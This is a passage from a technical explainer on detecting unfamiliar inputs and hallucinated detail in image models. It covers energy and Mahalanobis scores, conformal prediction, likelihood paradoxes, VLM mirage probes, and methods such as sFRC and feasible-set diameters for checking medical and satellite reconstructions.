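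The other common measure is the false-positive rate at 95% recall, or FPR95. Researchers set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass without being flagged, then measure the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. These are false positives because "positive" here means familiar. If the detector with a d′ of 2.93 had unfamiliar images as its targets, it would flag 5% of familiar images and 90% of unfamiliar ones. It would miss the other 10% of unfamiliar images, so its FPR95 would be 10%. If the scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC is the share of a standard bell curve below d′/√2, or about 98% for this detector.

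### Softmax confidence and the energy score

The simplest familiarity score is the softmax probability of the top label. Suppose a classifier with three labels gives one image the scores (10, 0, 0) and another the scores (2, −8, −8). Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, which are the same for both images, so the top label gets a probability of 99.99% each time, even though the first image matched its label much more strongly.

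Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it:

E = −log(e^(f_1) + e^(f_2) + … + e^(f_K))

The energy, E, is about −10 for the first image and −2 for the second, and lower energy counts as more familiar. The logarithm of the top softmax probability equals the energy plus the top score, which is −10 + 10 for the first image and −2 + 2 for the second. Both sums are almost exactly zero, so the top probability is close to 1 for both images.

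Liu and colleagues give an example from a network trained on the object photographs in CIFAR-10. The network was almost equally confident about one of these photographs (100%) and a picture of a house number (99%), but the photograph had an energy of −11.19 and the house number −7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, using energy instead of softmax confidence lowered the average FPR95 from 51% to 33% but raised the average AUROC by only one percentage point.

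Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar images by raising the score of the correct label. Training tends to have this effect but does not guarantee it, because the loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding 5 to all of an image's scores, for example, would lower its energy without changing the loss.

Later tests showed that this tendency can reverse. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 23 detectors on ordinary photographs, medical images and industrial inspection images. On ImageNet, energy had an AUROC of 41.7%, compared with 77.9% for softmax. On video frames from inside the body, energy had 32.9% and softmax 40.0%, both worse than chance.

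### Distance from familiar features

Another approach measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance. For each label c, the program calculates the average features μ_c of the training images, and it also calculates Σ, which describes how much the features normally vary around these averages. An image with features φ then has the distance

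d_c = (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c)

and the program uses the distance to the nearest label. Dividing by the normal variation is what makes this better than an ordinary distance. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and an unrelated feature has one of 10, being 5 away from the average adds 25 to the distance for the first feature but only 0.25 for the second.

The table shows average AUROC from the comparison by Krumpl and colleagues.

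| Score | Photographs | Medical | Industrial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 81.5% | 57.8% | 73.1% | 70.8% |
| Energy | 70.1% | 55.1% | 67.3% | 64.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 80.8% | 83.5% | 95.3% | 86.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, weighted layers | 74.8% | 98.4% | 93.8% | 89.0% |
| PRISM | 90.4% | 94.9% | 96.6% | 93.9% |

Choosing a layer is much of the difficulty. Early layers respond to texture and colour, so they may help detect images taken with a different microscope, while later layers respond more to the kind of object. The weighted version combines several layers, but it needs examples of unfamiliar images to set the weights. Its medical result was excellent, but its AUROC on ImageNet was only 54.4%.

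Krumpl and colleagues' method, PRISM, avoids the weights by joining the features from all the chosen layers into one list. It finds the 512 directions in which familiar images vary most, calculates the Mahalanobis distance within them, and multiplies that distance by how much of the image's features those directions leave out. PRISM added less than 1% to the running time with batches of at least 16 images.

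All these methods can only use features that the network has learned. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could flag dogs. Its AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than chance. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped.

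Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. It still made errors on difficult ImageNet tests, even with features from the largest DINOv2 model. A more flexible classifier might separate some of the remaining images, so Li and colleagues overstate slightly when they call these errors irreducible.

Li and colleagues object to softmax scores because uncertainty about a label differs from unfamiliarity. An ordinary photograph of a desk may contain a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, so a network could reasonably split its confidence among three labels. In their tests, softmax-type scores distinguished familiar photographs that had several correct labels from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60%.

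### Disagreement between networks

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting weights. Engineers average their probabilities and can also measure how much the networks disagree:

disagreement = entropy of the average − average of the entropies

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Suppose one network gives "cat" 99% and "dog" 1%, and another gives the reverse. Their average is 50% each, which has an entropy of 0.693, but each network's own entropy is only 0.056. The difference, 0.637, measures their disagreement. If both networks had given 50% each, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero. An ensemble can therefore distinguish an ambiguous picture from one that the networks have learned to handle differently.

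Using five networks takes about five times the computation of using one, and they can still all make the same mistake. Separately trained networks often did this on the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved.

Li and colleagues argue that disagreement between networks should become less useful for detecting unfamiliar images as training data grows, because the networks should agree more even though such images still occur. They tested this with a statistical approximation to an ensemble, which varied only the last layer of a network that sorted pictures into three categories. Detection got worse as the training set grew. This supports their argument but doesn't show how fast a real ensemble would become less useful, since full networks trained separately may keep more of their differences.

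### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels, and guarantees how often the set will contain the correct one. The method works with any classifier. An engineer who wants the set to be right 90% of the time could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 99 new images with known labels, called the calibration set.
2. For each image, calculate 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
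3. Sort these 99 numbers and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For every future image, include all labels with a probability of at least 20% (1 − 0.8).

The proof relies on ranking the new image's number among those of the calibration images. If the new image comes from the same source as they do, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the first 90, in which case the set contains the correct label. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor classifier produces larger sets.

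The 90% is an average over images and possible calibration sets, so the rate can differ widely between groups of images. Suppose 80% of a hospital's scans are easy and 20% are hard, and the prediction sets contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of the easy scans and 70% of the hard ones. The average is 90%. If another hospital uses the same threshold but 80% of its scans are hard, the average falls to 75%. The ranking argument no longer applies there because the new images don't come from the same source as the calibration images. Engineers can correct for a known change in the mixture by weighting the calibration images, but they seldom know exactly what has changed.

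An unfamiliar object causes a worse failure, because the correct label may not be among those the detector can assign. A detector that labels a horse as a pedestrian with 99% confidence would produce a set with only that label, and a one-label set normally indicates an easy image.

The same ranking method can set the threshold for a familiarity score. It can guarantee that the detector flags no more than 5% of familiar images on average, but not how many unfamiliar ones the detector will catch.

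### Why unfamiliar images can look more likely

A generative model trained on familiar images can calculate how likely it would be to produce a given image. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that flagging images with a low likelihood can completely fail to detect unfamiliar ones, although it seems more direct than using a classifier's scores.

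A model called Glow, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, rated pictures of house numbers as more likely than new photographs from CIFAR-10. Likelihood was measured in bits per colour value, where fewer bits mean a more likely image. The new photographs averaged 3.46 bits and the house numbers 2.39, a difference of about 3,300 bits across the 3,072 colour values in each image. Images of a single colour were rated as even more likely, at 0.59 bits. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference. A model trained on house numbers did not make the reverse error of rating CIFAR-10 photographs as more likely.

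Simple statistics can produce the same result. Suppose a model treats every pixel as an independent draw from a bell curve with variance s². If test images have the same average but a variance of v, their average log-likelihood per pixel is

−½ log(2πs²) − v / (2s²)

This rises as v falls, so the model assigns higher likelihood to images that vary less than its training images. Images of house numbers have nearly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less. Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar result for a restricted version of Glow, and found that making photographs greyer raised their likelihood.

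Likelihood also differs from how typical an image is. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but nobody would expect to see it. Almost every real sequence has about 600 heads, because there are vastly more such sequences. Similarly, a plain grey image can have a high likelihood without being typical.

A perfect model would not solve this. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on a formula for the average log-likelihood of familiar images minus that of unfamiliar ones. For a model that has learned the familiar images perfectly, it reduces to

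difference = D + H(unfamiliar) − H(familiar)

D measures how much the two kinds of image differ and is never negative. H is entropy, which here measures how varied and complex the images are. If the unfamiliar images are simple enough, the difference in likelihood is negative and they look more likely than the familiar ones.

Some proposed corrections subtract the likelihood assigned by a second, more general model, or adjust for how small a file the image compresses to. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) instead proposes flagging images with unusually high or low likelihoods. This would catch a plain grey image, but it fails when familiar and unfamiliar images have similar likelihoods, as the paper reports for a model trained on celebrity faces and tested on CIFAR photographs.

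Kim and Yoon add noise to each test image before calculating its likelihood, and they add more when the image's features are less similar to those of the training images. The noise makes unfamiliar images more complex, which lowers their likelihood. This corrected the order of likelihoods in ten pairs of datasets, so that unfamiliar images ranked below familiar ones. The method worked about as well when they gave the model only the noise, without the image, which suggests that detection depends mostly on the feature comparison.

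Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, have a similar weakness. One test adds noise to an image, uses the model to remove it and measures the error, on the assumption that the error will be larger for unfamiliar images. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove that the error can be smaller for unfamiliar images that are easier to denoise. Their detector also measures how strongly the model's internal features react to small changes in the image. It improved average AUROC by about 6 percentage points over the best earlier method and ran more than 30 times faster.

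### Results on near and far images

Researchers call unfamiliar images "near" if they resemble the training categories and "far" if they don't. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) states that the standard ImageNet benchmark divides these images by how hard they are to detect, which makes the division partly circular.

The table combines results from two papers. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 scores on the features and outputs of EVA02-L, a highly accurate ImageNet classifier. The table shows only the best score's result for each dataset, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes a detector based on CLIP.

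| Detector | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Type | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-L, best score | ImageNet | Plants | Far | 1.2% |
| EVA02-L, best score | ImageNet | Textures | Far | 21.2% |
| EVA02-L, best score | ImageNet | NINCO (hand-checked objects) | Near | 16.9% |
| EVA02-L, best score | ImageNet | Fi-ImageNet-1k | Near | 65.0% |
| CLIP-based | ImageNet | Textures | Far | 18.2% |
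| CLIP-based | ImageNet | NINCO | Near | 60.9% |
| CLIP-based | CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | Far | 0.01% |
| CLIP-based | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Near | 60.1% |

Fi-ImageNet-1k contains 655 pictures that were in ImageNet by mistake. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". Human annotators had once accepted the wrong labels, so the pictures are much harder than a random sample of unfamiliar objects. They are a good test of plausible errors, but the 65% figure does not estimate how often a detector would fail in normal use.

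A VLM can compare an image with names of things both inside and outside the training categories. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the best ordinary score with the VLM SigLIP2-g had an FPR95 of 71.8%. Adding about 19,600 names of similar things, written by a language model, reduced the FPR95 to 51.3%. When Rozumnyi and colleagues instead supplied the correct names of the 522 kinds of object in the test, the FPR95 fell to 6.0%. The VLM's features therefore contained nearly all the necessary information, but using it required knowing in advance which objects might appear.

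Several of these methods detect static more easily. Static has very high entropy, so a likelihood model should reject it, even though the same model accepts plain colours. When Kim and Yoon added a little random noise to the house-number images, the images' likelihood fell so far that AUROC approached 100%. Training a classifier on noise also makes it unsure about noise, though this did not reliably help Hein and colleagues' networks with unfamiliar objects. Feature distance works well on most far images but often misses near ones. Softmax and energy scores are less dependable, even on far images. Krumpl and colleagues found that some scores of this type got worse on the most extreme inputs.

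None of these scores is designed to catch errors on familiar images. If a VLM is given an ordinary photograph of a plate and reports a fork that isn't there, the photograph has nothing unusual for the scores to detect.

### Comparing a VLM's answers with and without the image

A simple way to check whether a VLM is using an image is to ask the same question again without it. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the image. But an unchanged answer does not prove an error. A model asked how many legs an ordinary puma has in a picture should say "four", and would say the same without the picture. A changed answer shows that the image had some effect, but not that the model described it correctly.

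Visual contrastive decoding applies this comparison to each token while the model is writing. The model calculates its scores once with the original image and once with a distorted copy, usually one covered in noise. The program then combines them:

adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with original − a × score with distorted copy

The number a sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the original image gives "yes" a score of 2 and "no" a score of 1.5, while the distorted copy gives them 2.5 and 0.5. With a = 1, "yes" gets 2 × 2 − 2.5 = 1.5 and "no" gets 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the answer changes to "no". The scores from the distorted copy showed a preference for "yes" that did not come from visual detail. Subtraction can also promote a nonsensical token, so the program normally considers only tokens that were reasonably probable with the original image.

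This correction can make an error worse if the expectation comes from the rest of the scene. In the experiment by Lan and colleagues, "yes" led by 1.05 even after an image editor had replaced the object, and "no" led by 0.14 when the image was black. Using the black image as the distorted copy, with a = 1, would increase the wrong answer's lead to 2 × 1.05 + 0.14 = 2.24. A copy that hid only the object would be a fairer comparison, but making one requires knowing where the supposed object is.

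Contrastive decoding roughly doubles the computation, because the model processes a second version of the input for every token. It also requires access to the model's scores, which many commercial services don't provide. Asking the question twice also takes a second run, but it works with any service.

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Poison as Cure*, change the image instead of the scores. They add faint noise, chosen by a search to make a model's response to the image differ more from its response to a distorted copy. They report fewer invented objects in eight models on two benchmarks. The search requires extra computation, but using a proxy model to find the noise reduced this to about an eighth with similar results.

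### Mirage Probes and internal activity

A single run might be enough to detect a mirage if a model's internal activity showed when it was ignoring an image. *Mirage Probes*, by Ben-Levi and colleagues, tests for such a signal in two open VLMs, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

The researchers needed examples of answers that did and did not depend on the image. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each benchmark question in four ways without changing its meaning, and the VLM answered every version with and without the image. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer both times in similar words. They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model expressed uncertainty or said it could not answer. They excluded cases where the model gave confident but different answers with and without the image.

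Sometimes one wording of a question led to a mirage-like answer and another did not. Ben-Levi and colleagues paired these answers so that they would be hard to tell apart by topic, since both concerned the same image and almost the same question.

They then trained linear probes on the activity recorded with the image present. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activity by a learned weight, adds up the results and uses the sum to predict one of two labels. As a baseline, they trained a simple text classifier on the words of the answers alone. They also tried a "difference probe", which used the activity with the image minus the activity without it. The table shows accuracy after training on the paired answers. Guessing would give 50%.

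| Benchmark and model | Text only | Linear probe | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology), Ovis | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| VQA-RAD (radiology), Qwen | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic), Ovis | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic), Qwen | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| MedXpertQA (medical), Ovis | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| MedXpertQA (medical), Qwen | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

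With paired answers, the linear probes always beat the text baseline, but sometimes only slightly. Ovis had just 18 paired examples from MedXpertQA, so its probe's 1.3-point lead there means little. With unpaired answers, the text baseline was more accurate than the probes on all three benchmarks for both models, so a probe trained on such answers could succeed by picking up differences in wording.

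The difference probe was highly accurate, but the researchers had assigned the labels by comparing answers with and without the image, and the probe compares activity from the same two runs. It may therefore largely detect whether the model declined to answer without the image, which a program could check by reading the answer. The probe also needs both runs, so it would not save any computation.

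A larger problem is that the label only describes behaviour. A model might use a normal X-ray to answer "normal", then guess "normal" when the image is missing. The label would be "mirage-like" even though the model had used the image. A model that declines to answer without an image could also ignore the image when it has one. Nobody has an independent record of which answers depended on the image, so the 75% accuracy at predicting the label doesn't measure how accurately mirages are detected.

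Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from clues in the question. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that does not exist. They point out that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the question text did not, on average, help Ovis find the correct answer. But the benchmarks differ in other ways, and the researchers did not test whether altering the internal activity changed the answers.

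### When a system should decline to answer

A warning is useful only if it leads to action. The system could pass the image to a person, request another image or decline to answer (abstention). Engineers compare coverage, the share of inputs that the system still answers, with the error rate among those answers.

Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 images. If it declines the 200 images with the lowest confidence scores and these include 60 of the errors, coverage falls to 80% and the error rate falls from 10% to 5% (40 errors in 800 answers). If the scores were unrelated to accuracy, those 200 images would include about 20 errors, and the error rate would stay at about 10% even though people would have 200 more images to check.

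The benefit depends on which errors occur. In a set of 10,000 images of which 1% are unfamiliar, a threshold that flags 5% of familiar images would flag 495 of them. With the FPR95 of 1.2% for plants, the detector would also flag 99 of the 100 unfamiliar images. With the 65% for Fi-ImageNet-1k, it would flag only 35 of them, so people would have to check 530 images to find those 35, and the other 65 would pass as normal. The VLMs retrained in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* have a similar weakness with wrong images from the right field.

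Declining too readily is also a problem when the system could still read the unfamiliar input. A hospital that buys a new scanner would usually prefer a system that works on the scanner's images to one that rejects them all. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about a varied set of unrelated pictures. This improved detection of most unfamiliar objects but lowered accuracy on altered pictures of familiar ones by more than 10%.

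## Checking reconstructed images for false detail

Reconstruction programs usually don't provide a confidence score with an image, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs may not flag a scan of an ordinary patient. Engineers therefore check the image itself. They can compare it with a more complete scan of the same patient, or work out which other realistic images would have produced the same measurements.

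### Why a good overall score can hide a false lesion

The usual measure of image quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares an image with a reference:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(L² / mean squared error)

L is the largest possible pixel value. The score is in decibels, and higher is better. An MRI image of 320 by 320 pixels, with values from 0 to 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, has a PSNR of 30.5. Adding a false lesion of 6 by 6 pixels that is 0.3 too bright lowers the score only to 30.3, because it affects just 36 of the 102,400 pixels. If the software that adds the lesion also reduces the noise to 0.02, the score rises to 33.6, which is higher than the score of the noisier image without the lesion.

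The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows, and identical images score 1. The score is normally an average over all the windows, so a lesion that appears in only one image has little effect on the score if it covers only a few windows.

Looking only at small areas does not solve the problem. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026), Kc, Zeng and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calculated SSIM and similar measures on patches with known errors. They found no pattern that separated these patches from faithful ones, even when they looked at coarse and fine detail separately. They had more success with Fourier ring correlation, which measures how well two images agree at each level of detail.

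### Comparing patches frequency by frequency

Their method, scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), cuts the reconstruction and a reference image into matching patches. It then describes each patch as a sum of waves and groups the waves into "rings" of similar frequency. Low-frequency rings hold the coarse layout and high-frequency rings the fine detail. The agreement between two patches in ring q is

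FRC(q) = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² × Σ|F₂|²)

F₁ and F₂ are complex numbers that give the strength of a wave and the position of its peaks in each of the two patches. Each sum covers all the waves in the ring, and the asterisk marks the complex conjugate. The product F₁F₂* is large and positive when the waves line up.

Suppose a ring has two waves, with strengths 3 and 4 in the reference. If the reconstruction also has 3 and 4, the agreement is 25/25 = 1. If it has 4 and −3, its detail is just as strong, but the agreement is (12 − 12)/25 = 0. A network can therefore produce detail of the right sharpness that has zero agreement with the reference.

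Agreement normally starts close to 1 in the coarsest rings and falls as the rings get finer. The program finds the frequency at which agreement drops below a fixed level, 0.5 for CT and 0.75 for MRI. If that frequency is at or below the hallucination threshold, the program flags the patch. Even two complete scans of the same person differ in the finest detail, which is mostly noise, so a hallucination threshold set too high would flag almost everything.

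Experts can set the hallucination threshold by marking patches they know to be false. If agreement in three such patches fails at 22%, 28% and 31% of the highest frequency the pixels can show, they set the threshold just above 31% so that the program flags all three. For CT, Kc and colleagues consulted a medical officer and marked plaque-like spots, indentations and distorted shapes in five images. This gave a threshold of about 34%, which they lowered to 32% because the lower value still caught all three kinds of error.

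When the scanner's mathematics is known, theory can replace the experts in choosing the settings. For MRI, the researchers calculated hallucination maps for one brain image, using the null-space comparison that Bhadra and colleagues devised. They then chose the settings whose flagged patches best matched the maps, which again gave a threshold of about 32%.

### What the method flagged in CT scans

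In the first test, two networks enlarged CT images that the researchers had shrunk by a factor of four. The networks were trained on smoothly processed scans of six patients. The test used 188 images from another patient in two versions, one processed smoothly and the other made sharper, a style unfamiliar to the networks. The table shows the share of 12,032 patches that the program flagged in each version.

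| Enlargement method | Smooth (familiar) | Sharp (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| SRGAN network | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| SR-WGAN network | 4.2% | 7.5% |
| Bicubic interpolation, no training | 36.8% | 39.0% |

Both networks did much worse on the sharp images, although the patient was the same. Bicubic interpolation, a fixed formula, did only slightly worse on them, so the extra difficulty of the sharp images probably explains little of the networks' increase in error.

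SR-WGAN had higher PSNR and SSIM than SRGAN on both versions, but also more flagged patches. Kc and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra flags may be false alarms. In one confirmed error, SRGAN turned fat into what looked like air, which could seriously mislead a doctor because radiologists look for even small amounts of air where none should be. In another image, the network split one loop of bowel into two.

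sFRC counts lost detail as well as added detail, so a flag does not necessarily mean invented anatomy. Interpolation has a high rate because it mainly blurs. The method also flags most patches in images with ordinary faults such as streaks, which a radiologist would recognise anyway. Someone has to look at the flagged patches to find out what went wrong.

The CT evidence is also narrow because all the test images and the five images used to set the threshold came from one patient.

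The second CT test used PAIL, a recent method that combines neural networks with the physics of the scanner. PAIL reconstructed an image from 36 X-ray views, compared with 2,200 in the full data. sFRC flagged nothing at a threshold of about 32%. With a threshold of 48% and smaller patches, it flagged several areas, and a medical officer confirmed errors that included false dark bands and a blurred bowel wall. The result therefore depended on the settings, much as a detector's false alarms depend on its criterion.

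### Results for MRI and the Hallucination Index

For MRI, Kc and colleagues tested a U-Net on four brain scans of children. The U-Net came from the study by Bhadra and colleagues and had learned from scans of adults. The table compares the U-Net with total variation and the inverse Fourier transform, a standard calculation that adds no learned detail.

| Method | Share of data used | SSIM | Hellinger distance | Flagged patches |
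|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Fourier transform | Nearly all | 0.96 | 0.264 | 1.0% |
| Inverse Fourier transform | Half | 0.95 | 0.240 | 11.2% |
| Inverse Fourier transform | A third | 0.92 | 0.233 | 30.6% |
| U-Net | A third | 0.93 | 0.230 | 21.9% |
| Total variation | A third | 0.93 | 0.223 | 21.4% |

The U-Net did better than the simple calculation from the same data, but had about twice as many flagged patches as the simple calculation with half the data. Total variation, which uses a hand-designed prior, did no better than the U-Net, and their results differed by only one patch out of 196.

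The fourth column tests the idea behind the Hallucination Index, which Tivnan and colleagues proposed in 2024. The index uses the Hellinger distance between the distributions of reconstructed and true images:

H = √(1 − Σ√(p × q))

Here p and q are the probabilities of the same outcome under the two distributions. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. A lower distance should be better, but the nearly complete scan had the highest distance in the table. This may be because it kept more of the noise, which changes the distribution of pixel values without adding false anatomy.

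The index also gives one number for the whole comparison, so it can't show where a false detail is. Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations in medical devices*, add that the threshold between a faithful reconstruction and a false one is hard to choose. Both criticisms are reasonable, but Kc and colleagues were comparing the index with their own method, on four MRI scans and the CT images of one patient.

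sFRC missed some errors, including changes to the folds of the brain that the hallucination maps also missed. A medical officer helped review the MRI patches that sFRC flagged and found something wrong in nearly all of them. This suggests that sFRC raises few false alarms, but the study does not estimate how many errors it misses.

Like the hallucination maps, sFRC needs a reference, so it suits a manufacturer's tests before a product goes into use. If a hospital already had the complete scan to compare against, it would not need the reconstruction.

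### Which other images fit the measurements

Iagaru and colleagues avoid the need for a reference by asking how different the true image could be. For measurements y, they define the feasible set as all the realistic images that could have produced y:

F_y = {x in M : ‖f(x) − y‖ < ε}

M is the set of realistic images, f(x) is what the scanner would measure from x without noise, and ε is an upper bound on the size of the noise. The diameter of the feasible set is the largest distance between any two images in it.

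In the two-pixel example, the scanner measures only the sum, which is 10. If (10, 0) and (0, 10) are the only realistic images, the feasible set contains both and its diameter is 14.1. For any answer z, the distances from z to the two images add up to at least the diameter, so one of those distances is at least half the diameter, or about 7.1. No method can guarantee an error smaller than half the diameter.

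The answer (5, 5) achieves this minimum, but it is not a realistic image. A method that produces only realistic images must return one of the two scenes, and its error may be as large as 14.1.

Iagaru and colleagues also give exact conditions for false detail. They consider a method whose output is always realistic and fits the measurements. Take an image x and a version of it with an extra detail, and consider measurements that either could have produced. The method falsely adds the detail to x if and only if it meets two conditions on these measurements:

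1. It returns the version with the detail exactly for at least one of them.
2. Its distance from that version is never more than a chosen limit, which can be at most half the size of the detail.

A false detail results from a method being very accurate about a different image. For example, a method that returns the pixel values (10, 0) whenever the sum is 10 makes no error on (10, 0), so it is always wrong about (0, 10), which has the same sum. An engineer can check for these conditions with a known image and a detail that could realistically be removed from it, without knowing the truth about a particular patient.

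Engineers sometimes add noise to the training data to make a network more stable, but this does not remove the problem. If a method reconstructs nearly the same realistic image from all measurements close to y, it will produce false detail for some other image in the feasible set. Only more informative measurements, or better knowledge of which images can occur, will shrink that set.

### Estimating the least possible error

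Nobody has a complete list of realistic images, so the researchers estimate the diameter from a large collection:

1. Calculate what the scanner would measure for each image in the collection.
2. Keep the images whose measurements match the new ones to within the noise.
3. Find the two remaining images that differ most. Half the distance between them is the estimated minimum error.

Adding images to the collection can never lower the estimate, so it approaches the true diameter from below. A large estimate is therefore a real warning, but a small one may only mean that the collection lacks the relevant images. If no image matches, the method gives no result. An expert should also look at the two images, because a large numerical difference may not matter medically.

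Iagaru and colleagues measure distances within a chosen region, because distances over the whole image would hide small details for the same reason that PSNR does.

The minimum error also doesn't depend on how likely each scene is. If the bright pixel were on the left in 999 scenes out of 1,000, it would still be 7.1, even though a method that always returned (10, 0) would nearly always be right.

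### Tests on brain scans and satellite images

The automatic search failed on MRI. The researchers had more than 16,500 brain images and simulated scans at eight times the normal speed, but no two images had measurements so similar that noise could explain the difference.

In one manual method, a user copies a detail from another scan, keeps only its null-space part (the part the scanner cannot measure) and blends it into the reconstruction. The new image fits the measurements about as well as the old one. If it still looks realistic, the scanner could not have detected whether the detail was there. If the detail becomes unrecognisable, the scanner would have detected a real one, so a reconstruction that fits the data can be trusted to show whether that detail is present.

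Blood vessels and a cyst near the centre of the brain still looked realistic after this treatment. When the researchers simulated scans of the altered images, a U-Net's reconstructions did not show the added details, so it would have erased them from the image of a patient who really had them. A larger mass looked substantially different after the treatment, so a method whose output fits the measurements could not have invented it in its original form.

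This method only checks details that the user thinks of, and it requires a scanner whose measurements follow a known linear model. The researchers designed the alterations so that the scanner would barely detect them. The test shows that the altered images can look realistic, but it doesn't measure how many patients have such anatomy.

One experiment compared the theory with actual errors by exchanging the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space, between brain scans. In the 1,686 usable pairs, the larger of the U-Net's two errors was usually above the theoretical minimum but similar in size to it. The U-Net tended to produce an image that matched neither version.

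The satellite task was to sharpen Sentinel-2 images from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5 metres. With only 179 pairs of whole images, a match was very unlikely, so the researchers cut them into more than 160,000 small patches. The automatic search then found many sets of different patches that fitted the same blurred input. A diffusion model's errors were often close to the theoretical minimum, which suggests that its output was near the middle of each set, like (5, 5) in the two-pixel example.

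Treating patches separately can exaggerate the uncertainty. One result placed farmland in the middle of a forest, which fits the blurred patch but is unlikely given the surroundings.

The manual method gave more practical answers. Buildings in good and bad condition could produce the same blurred image, so no program could determine the real condition from that image. Trying to remove a group of houses only blurred them, because the satellite had recorded enough to show that something was there. An analyst could therefore trust that the houses existed, but not that the reconstruction showed the buildings' true condition.

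### When several reconstructions agree

Diffusion models start from random noise, so they can produce a different reconstruction each time. Some researchers generate many reconstructions and calculate the variance of each pixel across them, treating high variance as a sign of possible false detail. This takes more computing time but doesn't require a reference image.

In the two-pixel example, if a model has learned that both scenes are equally common, half its samples will be (10, 0) and half will be (0, 10). Each pixel then has a standard deviation of 5, which is a clear warning. If 99% of the training scenes had the bright pixel on the left, the standard deviation would fall to 1. If all of them did, every sample would be (10, 0) and the standard deviation would be zero, even when the true scene is (0, 10) and the error is 14.1.

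The sampled reconstructions agree because they share a prior, so drawing more of them does not help reveal false detail. Iagaru and colleagues warn that false detail can therefore have low variance across samples and look like a high-confidence feature. In one of their constructed satellite scenes, 7 of a diffusion model's 11 reconstructions were close to the same wrong image.

Low variance is therefore weaker evidence than high variance. It can mean that the measurements rule out the alternatives, or that the training data didn't include them. The feasible-set search has a similar weakness when its image collection is incomplete, but someone using the manual method can add a rare abnormality that is missing from both the collection and the model.

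### Samplers designed to add less false detail

Another approach changes how a diffusion model produces its image. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, divide each round of a common type of sampler into two steps. The prior step makes the image more realistic, and the measurement step makes it match the measured data more closely. The prior step can add false detail, and the measurement step won't remove it where the data barely constrain the image.

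The method makes the prior step more conservative. Before taking the step, the program moves the image a short distance in the opposite direction and recalculates the step from there. It then applies the recalculated step to the image as it was before the move. The rule for the measurement correction stays the same.

Three readers compared a new reconstruction method with a standard sampler on 1,000 photographs of faces, each with a large square hidden. They saw both reconstructions next to the true photograph. A majority preferred the new method for 102 faces and the standard one for 10, with no majority preference for the other 888. The paper's headline figure of 91% is the new method's share of the 112 faces with a majority preference. The new method led by 25 to 4 on blurred faces and by 8 to 3 on a wider range of blurred photographs, though the 8 to 3 result could easily be chance.

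The new sampler seems to help most when a large area of the image is missing, although a standard measure of realism got slightly worse in every test. None of the tests used medical scans. The sampler still uses the same trained model, so it cannot produce possibilities that the model never learned, and it doesn't mark which details are false.

A different technique, the null-space shuttle, prevents a network from changing the part of an image that the scanner measured. The network can still add false detail to the rest, and it can no longer remove noise from the measured part. Granstedt and colleagues conclude that no current technique prevents hallucinations completely.

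### How regulators might define the problem

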